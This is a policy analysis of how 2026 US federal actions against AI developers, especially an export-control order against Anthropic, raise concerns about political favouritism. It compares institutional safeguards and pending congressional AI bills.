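Federal officials gained power over AI companies in 2026, unlike health officials, who lost powers after the pandemic. The Commerce Department used part of a 2018 export law for the first time and won new promises from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon wide discretion over its suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling broadens the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of the rules. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

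In June, Trump also signed an executive order creating a voluntary testing framework. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether officials could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they stayed outside the framework. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order says it does not require licences.

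Kessler's threat may bring in more companies, but it gives them less reason to report problems voluntarily. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model a week after release can expect help with a repair from a regulator it trusts, but may prefer to fix the problem quietly if it thinks the regulator might use its report to shut down the model worldwide. Anthropic's experience gives other developers some reason to fear this, whatever they believe about the motive.

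The government has also refused to disclose information about the framework, according to The Information's November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the general criteria for restricting a model, nobody outside the government can check whether officials treat developers alike. Officials could publish those criteria without revealing how to misuse a model, while still withholding details that would help attackers, such as jailbreaks.

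The legal basis for the June order is also uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that people normally use AI models over the internet, and that the existing rules do not treat remote use as an export. The remote access bill that the House passed in January would extend the rules to cover it. No court tested this objection before the Commerce Department lifted the order, so a developer could still raise it against a similar order in future.

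Members of both parties questioned the approach at the July hearing. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, was concerned about ad hoc enforcement. BIS had requested $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine its policies instead of funding more enforcement. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a licensing process with clear standards if the government intends to switch models on and off. By December, members of Congress had introduced several competing proposals.

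### Suspicion of Biden's policies and of Anthropic

Many Republicans had similar suspicions about AI safety under Biden. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Critics called this a misuse of a law meant for emergencies. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, saying it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

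This was partly an ordinary disagreement about whether regulation would slow innovation. But the platform's language also implied that safety was a pretext for imposing political values, and some conservatives pointed to the order's provisions on discrimination. The order did contain such provisions, but its requirement that companies share test results about dangerous capabilities had no obvious connection to them.

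The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later, he cited national security in his own order to Anthropic, and his critics suspected a pretext. The renamed centre continued to test models, and Kessler named it when a Democrat asked who had assessed the risk. An organisation can keep much of its work when the party in power changes, even if the new government rejects the word "safety".

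In October 2025, before the Pentagon dispute became public, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it exaggerated dangers to win rules that would suit it. He also said it had consistently presented itself as a foe of the administration, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. The company had supported AI regulation in California, opposed a ten-year block on state AI laws proposed in Congress, and hired former Biden officials, including the AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly.

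Amodei replied that Anthropic had federal contracts, supported Trump's AI Action Plan, employed senior former Trump officials and preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws. Companies that want influence commonly hire people from both administrations, so such hiring is weak evidence for or against partisanship.

The accusation of self-interest is harder to dismiss, because a large developer can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small rival. But self-interest does not easily explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, though by then Lin had temporarily blocked the restrictions. Anthropic may have gained customers who admired its stand, but it could hardly have counted on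 that in February.

### Promises to the previous White House

Developers' promises to Biden's White House are another test of whether cooperation survives a change of president. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights from theft, and publish reports on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues, so they did not expire when Biden left office.

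Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security could score zero if it had published nothing about it, so these figures measure openness better than conduct. The study also did not compare companies' behaviour under Biden and Trump.

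Some companies became less consistent about safety reporting in early 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the usual safety documentation, which it published weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier. Both companies continued to publish reports on other models. Trump's election may have made them less worried about criticism from Washington, but they were also competing to release models quickly, which could explain the same lapses.

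Anthropic removed a reference to the Biden commitments from its website around the same time. After a watchdog group noticed, the company said it still stood by the commitments.

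## Institutional designs that limit political influence, and how well they work

The simplest way to keep politics out of a safety decision is to bar the president from firing the official who makes it, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for most federal regulators. Congress can still control how officials reach a decision, who checks it and how long it lasts.

### What Congress can still protect

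For about 90 years, Congress could create agencies, including the FTC, whose leaders the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, Trump removed two FTC commissioners, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, enforces them and judges cases, so its leaders must answer to the president.

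The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused, 5–4, to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence against her and a chance to respond. The majority relied on the history of the first national banks, which had also operated independently of the president. It added that the founders knew the harm that could come from "even the 'suspicion' of political manipulation of monetary policy". Suspicion could do similar harm to a regulator that can switch off AI models, but such a regulator would have no comparable history and probably could not claim the same exception.

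Central banks provide some of the best evidence that insulating an institution from politics can work. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 developed countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. But countries that especially disliked inflation may also have been more willing to create independent banks. Success is also harder to measure in AI safety, because nobody can count the disasters a regulator prevented.

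According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), *Slaughter* left open the possibility that some offices have no executive power, and the Court did not rule on agencies that belong to Congress or on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Congress might therefore be able to protect investigators who only publish findings, an evaluation office that reports to Congress, or a court that hears developers' appeals. The Court also did not decide whether civil-service rules can still protect an agency's ordinary staff.

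Congress can also specify which test an official must apply and what the official must publish, even if the president can fire that official. In his separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch urged the courts to enforce limits on how much power Congress hands to agencies. A law that let officials block any model they considered unsafe would be more vulnerable to that argument than one with a definite test.

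### Party-balanced commissions

The law allows no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners to belong to the same party. Minority-party commissioners can't outvote the majority, but they can see the same evidence and publish dissents, so they could publicly expose an attempt to punish a critic.

A president could try to get around this rule by choosing members of the other party who agree with the administration. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel looked for this in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), using campaign donations to estimate the views of several hundred appointees to more than 20 agencies. In recent decades, appointees from the other party have usually held views typical of that party, partly because the two parties' views now overlap little. The rule therefore does put people who disagree on the same commission. The study did not measure whether this made the commissions'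 decisions fairer or more trusted by the public.

The main weakness of limiting one party's seats is that the president doesn't have to fill the others. After Trump removed both Democratic commissioners, the FTC continued to operate with only Republicans. Congress could require votes from both parties before a commission acts, but then either party could block any action. The Federal Election Commission has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so it often deadlocks. It also lost its quorum in 2025. If an AI regulator deadlocked, a dangerous model could stay on the market, and a president who can fire commissioners could cause a deadlock at will.

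### Published criteria and expert advice

In September 2020, 62% of Americans told KFF they were worried that the Trump administration would pressure the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into approving a COVID-19 vaccine too soon. On October 6, the FDA published the evidence it would require for emergency authorisation, including a median of at least two months of safety data after the final dose. No company could meet that requirement before the presidential election on November 3. Because the FDA set its requirements before it saw any company's final results, it could not easily adjust them to suit a politician.

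According to Gallup, the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated rose from 50% in September to 58% in late October, before any company had announced that its vaccine worked. The guidance may have helped, as may Pfizer's October announcement that it would not apply before late November. Trump called the new requirements a "political hit job", so publishing them did not stop suspicion on his side.

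The White House had delayed the guidance, so the FDA published its requirements in briefing papers for an advisory committee. Trump could have fired the FDA's commissioner at any time. The case therefore suggests that published criteria can restrain political pressure even when an agency's head has no protection from removal, which makes them especially useful after *Slaughter*.

Outsiders did not know which AI models the Trump administration's unpublished review framework covered, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Publishing the framework would not solve everything, because a regulator with criteria for biological weapons and cyberattacks might encounter a danger that fits neither. The regulator would need a general power to address new dangers, and officials could misuse that power.

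Expert committees can apply criteria in public. In December 2020, the FDA's vaccine advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour of Pfizer's vaccine, and the agency authorised it the next day. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA went against about 22% of its committees' votes between 2008 and 2015, usually because it was stricter than its advisers. The FDA can legally overrule a committee, but doing so attracts attention. When it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, none of its advisers had voted that the main trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked. Three of them resigned, and Congress investigated.

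The earlier experiments found that expert backing sometimes increases public support and sometimes has no effect, so an expert committee may be more useful for checking officials than for persuading voters. It loses that value if officials can replace its members whenever they dislike the advice, as Kennedy did with the CDC's vaccine committee. Congress could give advisers fixed terms and let outside scientific bodies nominate them. Because advisers only make recommendations, these protections have a better chance of surviving *Slaughter*.

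### Written reasons and court review

In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the official reason "seems to have been contrived". The administration dropped the question two weeks later.

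Ross lost even though the Court agreed that he had the power to add the question and that the evidence could have justified it. The case is therefore an unusually clear example of judges rejecting a pretext rather than the policy itself. The challenge succeeded because Ross had to give a reason and the challengers obtained internal documents that contradicted it.

AI companies may have neither advantage, because export control decisions are mostly exempt from this kind of review and judges are reluctant to question national security claims. In 2018, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, although he had called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. The majority accepted that the restrictions had a plausible security purpose.

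Court review can also be too slow. Fifteen months passed between Ross's announcement and the ruling, and an AI developer might have replaced the restricted model twice in that time. An agency that loses can often try again with a better reason, but Ross had no time to do so because the government had to print the census forms.

### Investigators who cannot punish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, publishes the causes and recommends changes. It cannot make rules or fine anyone for breaking them. The NTSB was part of the Transportation Department until the 1970s, when Congress separated them because the board often had to investigate the department's failures.

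The NTSB says that regulators and companies adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, but this figure does not show how many of those changes would have happened anyway. Important changes can also take decades. Around 1970, the board began recommending automatic controls to prevent train collisions. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people.

People may also be more willing to confide in a body that cannot punish them. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes and near misses. NASA soon took over collecting the reports, because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations. Aviation workers have since sent in well over a million reports.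 They feared punishment rather than partisan motives, but the same arrangement could encourage reports from AI developers that distrust the government for any reason.

Inspectors general, who investigate the departments they work in, are another example. The tariff study described earlier found no link between political donations and decisions in the programme that an inspector general oversaw, though oversight was not the only difference between the programmes. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled that this was illegal but did not reinstate them.

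Trump also removed an NTSB member, Alvin Brown, in 2025. The Court's remark that some offices have no executive power might help Congress protect a purely investigative board. The NTSB would be harder to protect this way because it also decides pilots' appeals over suspended licences.

### Outside evaluators

Private evaluators, rather than government officials, could test models, which would make it harder for a president to dictate the result. But if a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please the developer.

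Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke a limit on particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show which mattered most.

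The original version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main AI bills, includes weaker protections. Under the July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a developer hires its own compliance auditor, but the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. A separate licensed evaluator judges whether the largest developers' safety measures are adequate, and the government's audit office reports every year on whether the evaluators are independent of the industry. Developers could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one.

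Licensing also creates a political risk, because an administration could deny or revoke licences for evaluators that criticise companies it favours. Assigning evaluators to models at random would reduce both this risk and the risk of developer influence, since neither the administration nor the developer could choose who examined a particular model.

Evaluators also need tests that people accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. Until those methods exist, two honest evaluators could disagree about the same model, and developers or officials could pick the answer they preferred. The White House's SI Force has nevertheless told developers of the most advanced models to hire external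 safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Expiry dates and shared authority

An expiry date forces officials to justify a restriction again or let it end. After the September 11 attacks, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but later made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in 2020. A national emergency declaration also expires after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed one concerning Iran every year since 1979. Expiry dates therefore seem to work best when someone other than the official who wants the power has to agree to renew it.

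Renewal can also give officials more leverage, because a developer that must renew its permission to operate every 90 days has a recurring reason to avoid criticising the government.

Sharing authority makes it harder for a single politician to control the outcome. In March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of that model in five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after, while the FAA said it had no basis to ground it. The United States followed one day later. People might have dismissed China's decision as political because China was in a trade dispute with the United States, but the same decision by regulators around the world was harder to dismiss.

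California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. If federal officials ignored a friendly company's violations, a state could still act. But Democrats govern all three states, so a company that supports Republicans might suspect state officials of bias too. Developers would also have to follow several sets of rules.

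### The bills before Congress

Congress has received several proposals that would combine a power to block dangerous models with what Amodei called "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted in Rozenshtein).

The earliest was a June discussion draft by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Cato Institute notes that most of the draft's major provisions would have expired. The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23 with sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to members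 of Congress.

The table compares the June order with the emergency powers in those two texts. The FRONTIER column draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The column on Anthropic's draft draws on Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's draft |
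|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who can remove the decision-maker | President, at will | President, at will | Congress, by impeachment |
| Test | None published | Imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
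| Speed | Immediate | Immediate if the danger is too urgent for notice | After a judge agrees |
| Challenge | Limited court review | Fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then federal courts | The developer can argue its case in court before the order |

The thresholds in the two texts are almost identical, and both resemble California's. Each text also limits the kinds of danger that count, such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The important difference is that under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the department would have to win in court first.

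Critics said this would make dangerous models harder to stop. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

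Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Gujarat experiment supports his concern, since auditors there gave false results even though their official fee did not depend on what they found.

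Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He accepted that the standard should not be so high that officials could never use it, and said the company would revise the draft's limits on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. But he mentions that workplace safety officials can already get an emergency court order without notifying the employer. A judge can therefore be involved without much delay if the law allows temporary orders.

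Neither text would clearly have prevented the June order. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency power. But Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, so he might have argued that he was acting for a different reason. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft bars any other official from suspending a model, while Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls. If Cimino is right, the government could still have used export controls against Anthropic under that draft, as it did in June.

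Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a separate bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Giving more departments this power makes it easier for an administration to choose the one with the weakest safeguards against political influence.

#### The December proposals

By December 4, Congress had three main proposals on advanced AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The president could remove the department's leaders at will, so protection against favouritism would depend on the procedures those leaders must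 follow.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could then hurt a critic by delaying a decision, without issuing an order that a court could review. A deadline for each decision would help. Routine approvals would also produce a record of how officials treated different developers, which one-off emergency orders do not.

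The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and, like the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. These evaluators would see more than outsiders do, but they would work for a department whose head the president can fire.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and say that officials could use the emergency power to block models only against a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). However, the Commerce Secretary would get that power almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. The Secretary could therefore use it for more than a year before the detailed safety standards existed.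 In 2020, by contrast, the FDA published its requirements before it made a decision.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warned that if a court struck down that version's federal transparency duties, its ban on state rules would survive, leaving neither federal nor state transparency rules in force. Maloy said the SAFE AI Act would let Utah, her Republican-led state, set safeguards. If Republican states also pass AI safety laws, state enforcement may look less partisan.

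### An invented emergency

Suppose that on a Monday morning, an evaluator finds that a popular chatbot can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The founder of the company that makes it is one of the president's best-known critics. Officials who have seen the test results think there is a 60% chance that the finding is right. If it is, each day the chatbot stays online carries a 1% chance that somebody will use it to cause a disaster. The risk of waiting n days is then

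0.6 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

Waiting three days for a judge carries a risk of 1.8%, compared with 15.6% for waiting 30 days for an expert committee. If the daily risk were 0.1%, officials could wait 30 days for about the same 1.8%. How much procedure a regulator can allow therefore depends heavily on the daily risk, which officials will have to guess.

Acting immediately removes nearly all of this risk, but many people will suspect revenge. In the earlier Bayesian example, an observer who was unsure of the regulator's motives put the chance that a restricted model was dangerous at 42%. Suppose independent reviewers examine each order within ten days, and uphold 90% of orders against dangerous models and 20% of orders against safe ones. The observer's estimate then rises to about 76% if they uphold the order and falls to about 8% if they reject it. A regulator can therefore act quickly and gain credibility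 later, provided the observer trusts the reviewers.

The other designs would help to different degrees:

- **A party-balanced commission** could vote the same day. A unanimous vote would be reassuring, but a vote along party lines would make the suspicion worse.
- **Published criteria** would show whether the chatbot had failed a test that its rivals had passed. They would not help if nobody had thought of this danger in advance.
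- **An evaluator that the company had chosen and paid** would be unusually convincing if it raised the alarm, because it had a financial reason to stay silent. For the same reason, its approval would mean less.
- **An investigator like the NTSB** would arrive too late to stop the danger, but might discover a year later whether officials had acted honestly.

A quick hearing would protect the company more than an expiry date would. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a provisional order last 45 days, but the June order lasted only 18, so that limit would not have shortened it. Even with a quick hearing, a mistaken ten-day order would cost the company $200 million if the chatbot earned $20 million a day. Officials who wanted to punish the founder might consider that enough, even if they expected to lose.

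None of these safeguards would work well if officials phoned a company and hinted that they might issue an order. If the company gave in to the threat, there would be no decision for a court to review. Congress could require officials to record and disclose such requests, much as the Tunney Act requires companies to disclose their contacts with officials about merger settlements.

### The case against insulation

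The first objection is that insulation weakens democracy. Voters can replace a president whose AI policy they dislike, but they cannot vote out a commissioner with a seven-year term or a private evaluator. Accountability to the president was central to the majority's reasoning in *Slaughter*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, replied that 140 years of political practice supported Congress's power to protect such officials. In her view, insulation can itself be a democratic choice because elected legislators create it and can repeal it. This argument is less persuasive when one party can block repeal for decades.

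Insulated officials may also come to depend on the industry. The companies have the best information about their models and can offer officials well-paid jobs, and an official whom no politician supervises may have less reason to resist this dependence. Regulators can rely heavily on a company's expertise even without insulation. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA, which was not insulated from the president, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft.

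Suspicion of industry influence already crosses party lines. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that the government, rather than AI companies, should set binding safety standards. The signatories included the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive group Public Citizen. People who share their view might see a rule that keeps politicians away from AI developers as a favour to the developers.

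Finally, experts can come to seem partisan even when they are independent of the government. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' group, is independent in this way. It began rating candidates for federal judgeships in the 1950s, and presidents of both parties consulted it before choosing nominees. Many Republicans came to believe that it favoured liberals. George W. Bush ended its early access to candidates in 2001, Barack Obama restored it, and Trump ended it again. The Republicans' complaint had some support, since Smelcer, Steigerwalt and Vining (2012) found that Democratic nominees to the appeals courts got better ratings than Republican nominees with similar qualifications.

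One way to reduce these problems is to let elected politicians decide how much risk is acceptable but keep them out of decisions about particular companies. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the limits of 50 people and $1 billion are political choices of this kind, and Congress can change them openly. The division is less clear elsewhere in the Act, because private evaluators must judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator may be good at estimating the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but has no special expertise in how much danger the public should accept for a useful product.
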